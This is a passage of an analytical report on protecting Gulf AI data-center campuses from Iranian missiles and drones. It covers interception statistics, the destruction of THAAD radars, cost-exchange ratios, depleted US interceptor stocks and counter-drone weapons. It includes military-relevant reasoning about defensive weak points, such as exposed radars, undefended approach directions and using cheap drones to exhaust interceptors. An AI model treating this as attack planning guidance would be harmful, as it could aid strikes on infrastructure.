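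Independent monitors haven't been able to settle how much of an attack layered air defense can stop. Analysts at Armed Conflict Location and Event Data, consulted for The New Arab's *Missile maths* (2026), record 50 interceptions as a single event when a government gives no locations, and the Gulf governments gave none. Official reports can also be wrong. According to Ukrainian News' *Iran destroys key US radar in Gulf region with airstrike*, both early attacks on Jordan were reported as intercepted, yet one of the most important American radars in the region was destroyed there.

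Even good data can yield very different success rates, depending on what is counted. During the war of June 2025, Iran launched 574 ballistic missiles at Israel. Israel and the United States intercepted 273, and 49 hit populated areas, infrastructure or bases, according to JINSA's *Shielded by Fire* (2025). The defenders intercepted 48 percent of all the missiles launched, or 85 percent of those that were either intercepted or did harm. The rate rises to 91 percent if every missile that did no harm counts as a success, because most of the other 252 presumably broke up in flight or fell on empty ground. For a data center's owner, the number of weapons that land on the site matters more than any of these rates.

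Interception rates have stayed high. In November, Thomas Harding (2026), in *Saudi Arabia shoots down 90 per cent of Houthi missiles*, reported an intelligence assessment that Saudi Arabia had stopped 252 of 278 attacks (91 percent) over five months by the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement in Yemen.

### Why 90 percent was not enough

In the first days of the war, around the time of the strikes on Amazon, the UAE intercepted 541 drones while 35 fell inside the country, according to Breaking Defense (2026). That is a success rate of 94 percent. To have even a 50 percent chance of stopping all 576, the UAE would have needed a 99.9 percent probability of intercepting each one.

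A site's risk depends on how many weapons head for it. If ten drones fly at a data center and the defense has a 94 percent chance of stopping each, there is a 46 percent chance that at least one arrives. The national rate also averages over places with very different protection. Iran's attacks on ships in the Gulf and the Strait of Hormuz give some idea of what happens outside the defended areas. By Cicurel's count, 14 of 26 known projectiles hit their targets.

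A successful interception can still cause damage. In early April, debris from destroyed weapons damaged energy sites, ports and telecommunications facilities, according to Long War Journal's *Despite ceasefire, Iran and its militias continue attacking regional states* (2026). Cluster warheads make this worse because they release 24 to 80 bomblets at high altitude and scatter them over several miles, so an interceptor has to reach the missile before it re-enters the atmosphere. The Israeli military assessed that more than half of the missiles Iran fired at Israel carried cluster warheads. The bomblets could damage a compute site's outdoor transformers and cooling equipment, though they can't penetrate a hardened shelter.

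Fainberg and Fadlon conclude that the UAE's defenses largely fulfilled their economic function, since critical infrastructure and financial activity continued with little disruption. That conclusion is fair for the country as a whole, but harder to apply to the customers who lost their banking and payment apps after two drones got through.

The 2026 record may also overstate how well defenses would protect a single site, because nobody has yet fired 50 ballistic missiles at one AI campus in a single salvo. Iran spread roughly 5,400 weapons over more than a dozen countries in about three weeks, which Cicurel thinks kept it from overwhelming any of them consistently. American and Israeli strikes on launchers also helped cut Iran's ballistic missile fire from over 430 on the first day to fewer than 30 a day in the second week.

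### The loss of the radars

Iran also attacked the sensors, and in the first days of the war it destroyed the AN/TPY-2 radar of an American THAAD battery at Muwaffaq Salti Air Base in Jordan. CNN identified the damage in satellite images, and an American official confirmed the loss to Bloomberg, according to TRT World's *Iran reportedly destroys $300M US missile defence radar in Jordan*. The battery had only one such radar, and the crew can't aim any of its interceptors without it or a substitute that supplies equally precise tracks.

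Iran also damaged at least one of the three faces of the AN/FPS-132 early-warning radar in Qatar on the first day, according to TWZ's *Iranian Attacks On Prized Missile Defense Radars Are A Wake-Up Call*. It hit buildings that housed radars for the UAE's two THAAD batteries, though the images don't show whether the equipment survived. Iran probably destroyed another AN/TPY-2, at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia, judging by later pictures described in UNITED24 Media's *Satellite Images Offer First Clear Evidence of Destroyed $500M US THAAD Radar*.

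Manufacturers had built only 16 AN/TPY-2 radars for all customers, and a new one takes years to build. The radars are hard to protect because they can't work behind thick concrete, and TWZ notes that a small drone with a grenade-sized charge could put one out of action for a long time. Cicurel thinks Iran reached several of the radars because sensors built to watch the upper sky can't reliably detect low drones. A THAAD battery therefore needs its own short-range defenses, which take guns, crews and small interceptors that a data center would also need.

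The effect of the radar losses on coverage is hard to measure. Later detection leaves less time for a second shot, and poorer tracking means that crews fire more interceptors per missile or miss altogether. Analysts described a significant gap in high-altitude surveillance, but ships and other ground radars could fill part of it, and the American military hurried to replace the radar in Jordan. Emirati figures show no collapse in interceptions. Between March 4 and March 8, after the first radar losses, the UAE detected another 49 ballistic missiles and intercepted 46, while two fell in the sea and one landed. In Israel, the share of missiles that hit populated areas rose from 3 percent in the first two weeks to about 27 percent between March 13 and 22, but Cicurel attributes most of the rise to cluster warheads.

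After the April ceasefire, the United States moved radars and launchers in Jordan to several separate locations, according to Aaj News' *US missile defence moves in Jordan exposed by satellite images*. Iran continued to target such equipment. In November, the Revolutionary Guards said they had sent six drones at an American air-defense radar in Bahrain, and Bahrain reported intercepting an aerial attack, according to The Irish Times' *Bahrain intercepts Iranian aerial attacks as Tehran says it attacked US base* (2026).

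### Abqaiq and the undefended direction

An air defense can miss an attack even with all its radars intact if they face the wrong way. On September 14, 2019, drones and cruise missiles hit Abqaiq, the plant that processes most of Saudi Arabia's crude oil, and the Khurais oil field. Saudi officials displayed the remains of 18 drones and 7 cruise missiles. The attack cut Saudi output by 5.7 million barrels a day, about half the total, and there were no reports that the defenses had stopped any of the weapons.

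Saudi Arabia had Patriot batteries and years of practice against Houthi missiles, but much of its air defense faced south, toward Yemen. The Houthis claimed the attack, and Feldstein attributes it to them. The Saudi and American governments said the weapons came from the north and blamed Iran, which denied responsibility.

The Patriot radar then in service covered only about a third of the horizon at a time, so a crew that pointed it toward the expected threat could miss a weapon coming from behind. Drones and cruise missiles also fly low enough to stay below a distant radar's horizon. Abqaiq had short-range guns and missiles, but these are of little use if no one warns the crews where to look.

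A compute site in the Gulf has the same exposure. Iranian drones can turn several times en route and approach from the landward side, and Iran's allies can launch from Yemen or Iraq. The defender has to watch every direction at low altitude all the time, which requires many small sensors or radar aircraft overhead. Australia sent an E-7A Wedgetail radar aircraft to the UAE in March, and the U.S. Navy began moving at least five E-2D Hawkeyes to the region.

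### What AI can add

Command software can help at several steps of the engagement. In tracking, a machine-learning classifier can help distinguish a drone from a bird, and software can combine signals from several sensors into a reliable track when they are too faint for one sensor alone. In a 2021 test in New Mexico, the U.S. Army's Integrated Air and Missile Defense Battle Command System, which Poland has also bought, merged data from Army and Marine Corps radars and two F-35 fighters. It then guided a Patriot interceptor to a mock cruise missile while another target jammed the radars. One successful test under jamming doesn't establish how likely the system is to destroy a given target. Such a network could have helped at Abqaiq if any sensor had been facing north.

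Threat ranking means working out which weapons matter most. Israel's Iron Dome, which stops short-range rockets, predicts where each rocket will land and does not fire at those heading for open ground. Israel applied the same reasoning in March, when officials acknowledged that the military was letting some cluster bomblets fall to save interceptors.

Weapon assignment extends the leakage formula to many targets at once. The software looks for the assignment that makes the expected damage

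D = Σ vⱼ (1 − pⱼ)^kⱼ

as small as possible, where vⱼ is the value of what weapon j would hit, pⱼ the kill probability against it and kⱼ the number of interceptors sent at it. Say that three interceptors remain for two missiles, one heading for a cluster worth 10 and the other for a warehouse worth 1, with p = 0.8. Sending two at the first missile and one at the second gives an expected loss of 0.6. The reverse gives 2.04.

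The number of ways to assign interceptors to targets grows fast, and ten of each allow ten billion assignments. But in 2007 Ravindra Ahuja and colleagues used ordinary optimization to find almost optimal solutions for 200 weapons and 200 targets within a few seconds. Machine learning might still help when information is incomplete or the next wave is uncertain. No algorithm can decide the values the optimization uses, however, and the host and the patron may disagree about them.

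Automation also has a poor record of identifying targets. In the 2003 Iraq war, the Patriot system mistook a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 for missiles, and Patriot batteries shot them down, killing three airmen. Software that gives a crew an answer sooner leaves more time to question it, but this helps only if the crew uses the time that way. Feldstein likewise argues that in attack planning, a system that gives officers about seventy seconds to decide pushes them toward approval.

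The best-documented use of AI in this war was in attack. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which uses Anthropic's Claude, helped American forces strike over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. It may have helped defend the Gulf indirectly, since destroying launchers reduces the number of missiles that Patriots have to stop. Public sources don't show how many of the destroyed launchers the software found, and intelligence reports that Feldstein cites suggest Iran regained the use of most of its missile sites.

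Faster software could also save interceptors by giving crews time to fire one and check the result before firing another, but the supply of interceptors would still limit how many missiles they can stop. The THAAD battery in the earlier example has 48 interceptors, each with a kill probability of 0.8, and faces 50 incoming missiles. If the crew fires in pairs until the launchers are empty, about 27 missiles get through on average. An assignment program would send one interceptor at each of 48 missiles and reduce that to about 12. However the software assigns them, 48 interceptors can destroy no more than about 38 missiles on average. By July 2026, the entire American stock was down to about 250 THAAD interceptors and fewer than 1,000 Patriots, according to Park in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*.

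## What does interception cost, and how long do the stocks last?

The cost-exchange ratio is what the defender spends to stop a weapon, divided by what the attacker spent on it. The newest Patriot interceptor, the PAC-3 MSE, costs $3.9 million, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). An Iranian Shahed-136 drone costs roughly $50,000 to produce, as Korte (2026) reports in Stars and Stripes. A crew that follows standard practice and fires two Patriots at one drone spends $7.8 million, so the ratio is

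7,800,000 / 50,000 = 156

Both prices are approximate, but no reasonable correction would bring the ratio close to 1. CSIS's *Last Rounds?* puts the cost of the American copy of the Shahed at $35,000, which would make the ratio 223. Defence Industry Europe's *Pentagon plans major THAAD and Patriot PAC-3 MSE interceptor purchases* reports a planned order of 2,798 PAC-3 MSEs for $12.2 billion, or about $4.4 million each.

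Defenders mostly avoided that cost by using helicopters and jets, though CSIS thinks the Gulf states may have fired some Patriots at drones in the first days of the war. The AIM-120, an air-to-air missile that jets used against drones, costs about $1 million, which is still about 20 times the cost of a drone. Cheaper anti-drone weapons exist, but neither the United States nor its Gulf partners had enough of them.

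### When an expensive shot is worth it

A commander who sees a drone coming has to compare the price of the interceptor with the damage the drone would do. What Iran paid for the drone doesn't matter at that moment. On cost alone, firing makes sense if

price of the interceptors < reduction in the chance of a hit × loss from a hit

A realistic loss from a single drone is a few days of work, not the whole first phase of Stargate UAE, which has a reported price of $30 billion. Epoch AI puts the computing hardware in a typical gigawatt site at $30 billion. If that hardware lasts five years, each idle day wastes about $16 million, and a six-day outage costs about $100 million before repairs.

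If a drone has a 50 percent chance of causing such an outage, the expected loss is $50 million. Two interceptors with a kill probability of 80 percent each reduce it to $2 million, so the defender spends $7.8 million to save $48 million. The first interceptor accounts for $40 million of the saving and the second for only $8 million, which is still twice its price. If the same drone were heading for a $1 million warehouse, a single Patriot interceptor would cost more than it could save.

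CSIS likewise argues that firing a million-dollar air-to-air missile is better than letting a drone through, but can't be a long-term solution. An attacker can send more drones, and the defender may run out of missiles long before it runs out of money. The UAE detected 1,422 drones in roughly the first nine days of the war. Firing two Patriots at each would have cost about $11 billion, against roughly $71 million for the drones. A rich state could pay that to protect its economy, but two shots at each drone would have taken 2,844 interceptors, more than the United States owned.

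### The interceptor missing from the next attack

When a crew cannot replace an interceptor, the cost of firing it is the damage it would have prevented later. Suppose a battery beside the campus has two Patriot interceptors left, and its crew expects no more for a week. The drone from the last example approaches. There is also a 30 percent chance that Iran will fire a ballistic missile at the campus that week, and that missile would do $1 billion of damage.

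Firing both interceptors at the drone saves $48 million on average. Keeping them for the missile saves 0.3 × 0.96 × $1 billion, or $288 million. If the crew has nothing else to fire, it should let the drone through unless the chance of a missile falls below 5 percent. The $3.9 million price barely affects the decision.

The attacker can exploit this by sending cheap drones first. If the defender fires Patriots at them, fewer interceptors will be left for the ballistic missiles that follow, even if every drone is shot down. There is no good substitute for Patriot and THAAD against those missiles. Navy ships carry interceptors that can stop them, but Park notes that the ships are generally too far away.

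### How many interceptors are left

The Pentagon keeps its stock figures secret, so CSIS estimates them from public budget papers. It assumes that interceptors have a shelf life of 20 years, so it adds up deliveries over that period and takes off 5 percent for training and testing. It then subtracts the interceptors that American forces have fired or the government has given away. For this war, it also used Pentagon statements, data from Gulf governments and the list of units in the region.

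According to a summary by Uncrowned Armory, CSIS estimated in April that the United States had 2,330 Patriot interceptors before the war and fired 1,060 to 1,430 of them in the 39 days before the ceasefire. CSIS also estimated that the country had 360 THAAD interceptors before the war and fired 190 to 290 of them. CSIS's July update, other reporting and an analysis by the Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative American think tank, differ on what remained.

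| Estimate | Patriots left | THAAD interceptors left |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS, April | 900 to 1,270 | 70 to 170 |
| CSIS, late July | 759 to 827 | 234 to 278 |
| CNN's sources, August 4 | About half the prewar stock | Just over a fifth of the prewar stock |
| Heritage Foundation, August 4 | 1,500 | 200 |

The THAAD stock did not grow during the war. CSIS raised its estimate of the prewar stock from 360 to 452, probably because the delivery records had changed. CSIS's *The Depleting Missile Defense Interceptor Inventory*, from December 2025, counted 534 interceptors delivered to the United States and another 100 that the Pentagon had bought but not yet received. It also cited reports that American crews had fired more than 150 in June 2025. At that time, budget papers showed no further deliveries until April 2027. Newer papers showed that some of the overdue interceptors were already arriving,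 according to Park, in *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*. CSIS's usual method gives these results without and with the extra 100:

534 × 0.95 − 150 ≈ 357

(534 + 100) × 0.95 − 150 ≈ 452

Both results are so close to the published estimates that the late deliveries almost certainly explain the revision. Park infers that the Pentagon got those deliveries by moving its own orders ahead of its allies' orders. Saudi Arabia and the UAE were among the allies waiting for THAAD.

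CNN's figures are harder to reconcile with the others. Cohen, Sciutto and Britzky cite several unnamed sources in *Nearly 80% of interceptors for a key missile defense system depleted*. If the prewar stock was 452, using 80 percent of it would leave about 90 interceptors, around a third of CSIS's figure from a week earlier. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the 80 percent figure untrue but gave no other number, according to Kurs' *The US spent 80% of its THAAD interceptor missiles*. The Heritage figure for Patriots is nearly twice CSIS's, even though Heritage labels it as PAC-3 MSEs alone and CSIS's count also includes older PAC-3s.

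CSIS's estimate has the best support. Its method is public, and unnamed American officials told NPR (*The soaring demand for Patriot missiles, from the Middle East to Ukraine*, 2026) and ABC News (*US stockpile of Patriot interceptors diminished by some 65%, think tank estimates*, 2026) that its figures looked about right. The administration denies that there is a shortage. President Trump said in September that "we have more munitions than we could ever possibly even think of using." But the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran* reports both that remark and a finding by the Pentagon's inspector general that the war had caused "strategic inventory shortfalls".

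These counts are now four months old. According to Winkie in *Iran war heats up while US weapon stocks remain depleted*, the Pentagon was receiving about 20 new Patriot interceptors a month in July. At that rate, its stock has grown by about 80 since then, minus any its crews have fired.

### How long they would last

With two interceptors for each target, the combined stock of Patriots and THAADs in CSIS's July figures could engage about 500 to 550 ballistic missiles. Iran fired more than 500 in the first four days of the war. At the second week's slower pace of about 30 a day, the same stock would last two to three weeks.

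That calculation overstates how many missiles American crews would have to engage, because Israel and the Gulf states have interceptors of their own. It also overstates how many interceptors the United States could send to the Gulf, because the country needs part of its stock in Europe, South Korea and the Pacific.

In May, Small Wars Journal's *Part 4* (2026) warned that renewed bombing of Iran could use up the THAAD and PAC-3 MSE stocks within weeks. Fighting resumed in July, but the stocks did not run out. By the end of that month the number of THAAD interceptors had hardly changed since the April ceasefire, and the Patriot stock had fallen by another 10 percent of its prewar level. Iran was launching fewer missiles than in March. How long the interceptors last therefore depends largely on how many missiles Iran still has and chooses to fire. The defender can influence that only by destroying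 launchers or reaching a settlement.

The shortage has already affected American strategy. *The Munitions Reckoning* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) cites a July 25 New York Times report that Trump had shelved plans to escalate the war partly because interceptor stocks were low. A patron that threatens to punish Iran for hitting a data center has to expect Iran to fire back, and it needs interceptors to defend against that retaliation. Low stocks therefore weaken deterrence by punishment as well as by denial.

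### Why replacements take years

Lockheed Martin makes about 650 Patriot PAC-3 MSE interceptors a year, and roughly half go to the United States. It also makes 96 THAAD interceptors a year. Axios' *Iran war drives multi-year missile defense gap* (2026) reports that the company plans to raise capacity to 2,000 PAC-3 MSEs and 400 THAAD interceptors a year under agreements with the Pentagon. It aims to reach the PAC-3 MSE target by 2030.

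In July the Army turned a one-year Patriot contract worth $4.7 billion into a seven-year one worth up to $58.6 billion, according to IntelliNews' *America's missile shield is running low just as Ukraine asks for more*. But CSIS estimates that an order now takes about 52 months from the budget request to the last delivery. Congress has to approve the money, officials have to negotiate a contract, and the first missile comes off the line about three years later. "What we're getting now are missiles that were funded in 2023," Mark Cancian of CSIS told the BBC, as quoted by Army Times (2026).

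Replacing the roughly 1,500 Patriots fired by late July would take more than six years at 20 a month. CSIS's forecast of three years or more is shorter because it assumes much larger orders. The Army has asked for 3,203 Patriots and 857 THAAD interceptors in its 2027 budget, and deliveries of both should begin around mid-2029. Park expects the THAAD stock to return to its prewar level by the end of that year.

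Even the prewar level was below what the Army wanted. The Army had already raised its target for PAC-3 MSE purchases from 3,376 to 13,773. CBS News' *Ousted general warned of years-long missile defense shortage before Iran war* reports that in December 2025, two months before the war, the Army's chief of staff, General Randy George, warned that the shortage of missile defense munitions would last into 2030. The war worsened an existing shortage, so an end to the fighting would not remove it.

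New factories abroad won't help much before then. Japan took three years to build its Patriot plant, and Germany had not produced a missile by July 2026, four years after work began on its production line. NATO expected the German plant to open in September and start deliveries early in 2027, but the first missiles would probably go to countries that have already placed orders.

### Who else needs the same missiles

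Defending a data center in Abu Dhabi means competing for interceptors with most of America's allies and the American military. Ukraine and 17 other countries use Patriot. Since 2020, American allies and partners have bought nearly 1,900 PAC-3 MSEs and more than 700 older Patriot interceptors, and many of those buyers are still waiting for deliveries.

The largest demand for interceptors comes from American planning for a war with China. The Heritage Foundation estimates that such a war would require 19,370 PAC-3 MSEs and 5,525 THAAD interceptors. Bombing launchers on the Chinese mainland, firing fewer interceptors at each missile and relying more on the Navy would reduce those requirements to 7,082 and 1,394. Even the lower numbers are several times any estimate of the present stock, so Pacific commanders have a reason to object to sending any interceptors to the Gulf.

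Two Gulf hosts, Saudi Arabia and the UAE, fired a large portion of their THAAD interceptors in the first campaign, Park writes. The UAE engaged 537 ballistic missiles before the April ceasefire. Firing two interceptors at each missile would have taken 1,074, more than a year and a half of global Patriot production, though the UAE also has other systems. Saudi Arabia has received only part of the 360 THAAD interceptors it ordered in 2017, and the UAE ordered 96 more in 2022. NPR reports that Gulf governments are asking when they will get more Patriots.

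Ukraine has received more than 600 Patriot interceptors from the United States and other allies, but Russian ballistic missiles are increasingly getting through its defenses. President Volodymyr Zelensky has pointed out that each Patriot fired in the Middle East is one that Ukraine can't have. Some European countries have paid to replace American weapons sent to Ukraine, which gives Ukraine its own funded claim on American weapons.

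An American defense official told the Associated Press that the U.S. military's shortage of interceptors in Europe is "beyond critical" (*U.S. Patriot missile stocks in Europe are 'beyond critical'*, 2026). The official said that American forces there could not stop a sustained ballistic missile attack and would struggle even with a single missile. A NATO official confirmed that inventories were low. Colonel Martin O'Donnell, a NATO military spokesman, publicly rejected the description and said that the alliance had enough to defend itself and still give some to Ukraine. Neither side published numbers. But the Pentagon moved missiles from Europe to the Middle East, and Ed Arnold of the Royal United Services Institute says that Germany and some other countries have Patriot systems but no missiles to fire from them.

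Asian allies have lost interceptors to the Gulf as well. South Korea objected when the United States prepared to send up to 48 THAAD interceptors, enough to fill one battery, from its territory to the Middle East, according to NOTUS, an American news site. Taiwan's deputy foreign minister, Chen Ming-chi, told Axios that resupplying the island would be very difficult once a Chinese invasion had begun, which is an argument for delivering Taiwan's missiles early.

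Each of these governments has an American promise or a signed contract, and several have both. A new promise to protect data centers would not add any interceptors before about 2029. Until then, the United States could keep that promise only by making someone else wait longer for interceptors or by moving missiles that already protect another place.

### What a promise to defend a data center is worth

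The supply of interceptors would be a bigger constraint than their price. Suppose the United States reserved 48 THAAD interceptors and 100 Patriots for the Abu Dhabi campus. At $15 million and $3.9 million each, they would cost about $1.1 billion, less than 4 percent of the price of the first phase. Launchers, radars and crews would cost extra, but OpenAI's partners could plausibly afford the interceptors. The reserve would take 17 to 21 percent of the American THAAD stock, as CSIS estimated it in July, and about an eighth of the Patriots. If CNN's sources are right about THAAD, it would take more than half of the remaining THAAD interceptors.

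Commanders are unlikely to reserve that many for a single commercial site. According to Army Times, CSIS expects low stocks to push the United States and its partners to conserve interceptors or fire only at the most dangerous threats. A Patriot battery can cover a small military base but not a whole city, however many interceptors it has.

A data center would probably rank below bases, cities and power plants for interceptors. Bases come first because they house American troops, along with the aircraft and air defenses that protect everything else. A missile that hits a city can kill hundreds of people, and any government would struggle to justify saving its interceptors for a computing cluster. Power and desalination plants keep people alive in a desert summer, and a data center also needs the power plant. Losing a cluster would be very expensive, but few people would die and the developer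 could keep copies of its models elsewhere.

Some sites would be better protected than this ranking suggests. Stargate UAE may benefit from the interceptors that protect nearby Al Dhafra Air Base. A cluster that runs military AI could move up the ranking, but it would also become a more lawful target. The patron may also value a site for its prestige, as Trump may value the Abu Dhabi campus. An ordinary cloud facility in an industrial district of Bahrain has none of these advantages.

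Iran can read the public estimates of interceptor stocks. If its commanders believe that the crew will save its last Patriots for the air base, a promise to defend the cluster won't discourage them much. Former defense secretary Leon Panetta has warned that rivals may now doubt America's ability to deter them, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings told CNN in July that he did not think deterrence of China or North Korea had suffered yet, but that nobody can measure the point at which it would, because that depends on what the adversary thinks. Iran's behavior is less reassuring, since it kept attacking Amazon's sites in Bahrain in July, when the Patriot stock was already down by more than half.

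A promise to defend a host's data centers is easier to keep against drones than against ballistic missiles. A patron can use guns, jammers and small interceptors instead of Patriots to stop drones like those that hit the Amazon sites in March. It could realistically promise the host those weapons now and ballistic missile defense only when production catches up, around 2030.

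## Can cheap interceptors, lasers and concrete protect a fixed campus?

In April 2026 the UAE asked to buy ten American counter-drone systems for $2.1 billion, according to *The Global Laser Weapon Wave*, published by the newsletter Laser Wars. The system, FS-LIDS, protects a fixed site with radar, cameras, jammers and small interceptors. At $210 million each, one would cost less than 1 percent as much as Stargate UAE's first phase, so a campus owner or its host can afford to fight drones. The harder questions are how many drones each weapon can handle at once and who will operate it.

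### Guns and small rockets

A modern anti-aircraft cannon uses radar to aim shells that burst just ahead of a drone and fill its path with metal pellets. A burst of fire costs between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars, and the gun reaches about 4 kilometers. Truck-mounted machine guns are cheaper and reach less than half as far. Ukraine combines mobile gun crews, automated anti-aircraft guns and interceptor drones in what it calls "small" air defense. Just Security's *How Ukraine Became a Drone Superpower* says this approach has reduced Ukraine's need for expensive missiles.

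Guns have very little time to fire. A Shahed flies at about 185 kilometers an hour and takes a minute to cover the last 3 kilometers. A cruise missile at 800 kilometers an hour covers the same distance in 13 seconds. Some of the shells that miss may come down on the site.

Guided rockets reach a little farther. The American APKWS kit adds laser guidance to an ordinary 70-millimeter rocket, for a total of roughly $25,000 to $40,000. American jets had used it against Houthi drones before this war. Someone has to keep a laser pointed at the drone until the rocket hits, which limits how many drones a crew can engage at once. Ukraine is developing cheap missiles too. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian P1-Sun drones intercept more than 3,000 Shahed-type drones* (2026), Hvozdiar, an adviser to Ukraine's defense ministry, puts the price of an interceptor missile at $20,000 to $30,000, which is still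 less than a Shahed costs.

### Interceptor drones

An interceptor drone is a small aircraft that rams a Shahed or explodes beside it. DroneXL's *Ukraine is scaling up interceptor drones* (2026) describes the P1-Sun, made by the Ukrainian company Skyfall, which takes off vertically and then tips forward 90 degrees so that its bullet-shaped nose points ahead. Radar operators tell the crew where the Shahed is heading, the crew sends the interceptor into its path, and a pilot usually steers the final approach by camera. Typical models fly at around 300 kilometers an hour and can reach a target 10 or 20 kilometers away.

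The Sting interceptor, from the Ukrainian company Wild Hornets, costs about $2,500, so the price of one new Patriot interceptor would buy more than 1,500 Stings. In March 2026, a two-person crew shot down 23 Shaheds with Stings in a single engagement.

The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine reports that more than 60 percent of interceptor missions succeed. If each attempt has a 60 percent chance and the attempts are independent, the probability that three interceptors all miss a given drone is 0.4³, or about 6 percent. Together the three cost $7,500, which compares well with a pair of Patriots if the crew has time for three attempts.

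By early 2026, interceptor drones accounted for a third of the Russian aerial targets that Ukraine destroyed, according to Air Force Times' *Novel interceptor drones bend air defense economics in Ukraine's favor* (2026). Over Kyiv in February, they accounted for more than 70 percent of downed Shaheds. The Kyiv figure is probably the better guide to a data center campus, since both are small areas where a defender can concentrate sensors and crews. Still, about 650 of 8,150 Shahed-type drones got through Ukraine's defenses in May, based on the official interception rate of nearly 92 percent cited in *Helping the Gulf and Ukraine Build Their Counter-Drone Partnership* (Dent and Tavares, 2026).

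Faster drones are a growing problem. Russia has begun using jet-powered models that fly at 400 to 500 kilometers an hour, and it plans to raise their share to as much as half of its attacks, according to a report cited in Defence Blog's *Ukraine’s small air defense network downs 3,500 drones in May*. An interceptor can't catch these drones from behind and has to meet them head-on. Crews also have less time to react. If radar first detects a low drone 38 kilometers away, they have 12 minutes against a Shahed but only five against a jet-powered drone flying at 450 kilometers an hour. Iran unveiled its own jet-powered Shahed in 2023.

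Ukrainian interceptors came late to the Gulf. Before an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers in Kuwait, American officers had urged commanders to adopt them, according to UNITED24 Media's *Pentagon Reportedly Ignored Calls to Use Ukrainian Interceptors*. Fortune (2026) reported that by March 20, Ukrainian teams were working with five countries in the region and Ukraine had sent interceptor units to help protect critical infrastructure there. Ukraine has since signed ten-year drone agreements with Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE.

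The UAE won exclusive Gulf rights to Skyfall's interceptor drones, but a critical lack of operators and incomplete integration with other systems hampered the first deliveries, according to Intelligence Online's *Abu Dhabi s'offre l'exclusivité des intercepteurs ukrainiens de Shahed* (2026). Dent and Tavares explain that Gulf crews are used to self-guiding missiles, while Ukrainian crews hunt each drone manually, which takes many more trained people. More autonomous interceptors would need fewer pilots, but Dent and Tavares doubt they will arrive soon enough for the Gulf. A patron may help a campus most by providing instructors and a shared radar picture.

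### Jamming

A jammer transmits radio noise that drowns out a drone's control link or its satellite navigation signal. It reaches several kilometers, costs almost nothing to use and can affect many drones at once. Small drones that depend on a pilot often crash or turn back when they lose the link. A Shahed attacking a building needs no pilot because its crew enters the target's coordinates before launch. Without satellite navigation, it relies on motion sensors, whose errors grow as it flies.

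Jamming satellite navigation helps less at a campus than at a single building. A drone that drifts 200 meters off course may miss the transformer it was aimed at, but on a site 5 kilometers across it could easily hit another one. Better antennas can resist jamming, and a drone that navigates by camera doesn't need the satellite signal. Jamming still plays a critical role in Ukraine but is losing effectiveness, according to FPRI's *Better Late Than Never* (2026). Near Al Dhafra Air Base, jammers could also interfere with friendly aircraft and the defender's interceptor drones, so someone has to coordinate who transmits and when.

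### Lasers

Directed energy weapons use a laser or microwave beam instead of a projectile. A laser weapon holds its beam on one spot until the drone's skin, wing or fuel tank fails. Johnson (2023) calls the time this takes the dwell time. Globes' *What happened to Iron Beam?* reports that Israel's 100-kilowatt Iron Beam needs several seconds per drone. Its range is about 10 kilometers, and manufacturers of such weapons often quote $3 to $5 a shot, according to DW's *China, US, Israel compete in fast-growing laser weapons race* (2026). But each Iron Beam costs tens of millions of shekels, or at least several million dollars.

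A laser can attack only one target at a time. Suppose it needs five seconds per drone and has a clear view of an incoming swarm for 60 seconds. It can stop at most

60 / 5 = 12

drones. If swinging the beam to each new drone and locking on takes another two seconds, it stops only eight. Out of a swarm of 20, 12 get through.

Dust, fog and humid air make this worse by scattering or absorbing part of the beam. If haze removes 20 percent of the light per kilometer, only about half of it reaches a drone 3 kilometers away (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). The dwell time then at least doubles, to ten seconds, and the laser stops five drones instead of eight. The beam also heats the air and dust in its path, which distorts and spreads the beam (thermal blooming). Adding power helps, but Iron Beam turns only about 30 percent of its electricity into light, and the rest becomes heat that the weapon has to get rid of.

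Lasers in the Gulf have to work in dust, humidity and heat. In Saudi Arabia, a Chinese laser called Silent Hunter could take 15 to 30 minutes to destroy a single drone, according to an unnamed official quoted in Defense Mirror's *China's 'Skyshield' Anti-drone System Underperforming in Saudi Arabia*. If that's right, it was too slow to stop Shaheds, which fly more than 45 kilometers in 15 minutes. Other lasers have done better in desert tests. Boeing (2024) reported that its compact lasers shot down drones in the Shahed's size class during an exercise with Saudi forces in the region, but the organizers of an exercise can choose the targets and the day.

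Lasers have had modest results in combat. The Jerusalem Post reported that Israeli lasers shot down 35 Hezbollah drones in the fall of 2024, the first such success in a war, while all of Israel's defenses together had shot down close to 1,000. Prototypes less powerful than Iron Beam shot down at least some of the 35. Israel declared Iron Beam operational in late 2025 but hardly used it against Iran in 2026. The air force explained in May that it needed 14 batteries to make a significant difference, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel to expand Iron Beam use*. By November, Israel was making strong progress on building more and expected to give lasers a larger role by the end of the year.

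The Financial Times reported that Israel had lent the UAE a version of Iron Beam, but Mike Huckabee, the American ambassador to Israel, did not confirm this when he discussed Israel's help to the UAE. Janes notes that Israel also has 50-kilowatt and 10-kilowatt models of the laser. Laser Wars found little public information on how the weapon performed in the UAE. Jared Keller, who runs the Laser Wars newsletter, told DW that the loan may have been more a diplomatic gesture than a practical one.

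Britain's DragonFire, a laser of about 50 kilowatts, has shot down fast drones in trials, and the Royal Navy planned to have it on a destroyer by 2027. INSS's *A Breakthrough for Air Defense* relays a report, citing a Ukrainian presidential adviser, that a Ukrainian laser shot down a jet-powered Russian drone for the first time. If lasers can do that regularly, they could fill the gap that fast drones have opened in Ukraine's defenses.

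### High-power microwaves

A microwave weapon emits a burst of radio energy that induces currents in a drone's wiring and disrupts its electronics. Its beam is wide enough to disable a group of drones at once, while a laser has to target them one at a time. In a 2025 demonstration, the American company Epirus brought down 49 small drones with a single pulse. A British prototype tested the same year cost about 10 pence a shot.

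Microwave weapons have a short range, up to a kilometer for the British one. The energy spreads out as it travels, so doubling the distance takes four times the power. A Shahed covers a kilometer in about 20 seconds, and if its electronics fail that close to the campus, the drone and its explosives may still crash into the site. Good shielding can protect a drone's wiring. A badly aimed pulse might also disrupt the campus's own cooling controls. The best-known results come from tests on small drones, so they are weak evidence of how the weapons would perform against a wave of Shaheds. A microwave weapon could serve as the last line of defense around the most important equipment.

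### What a campus makes easier and harder

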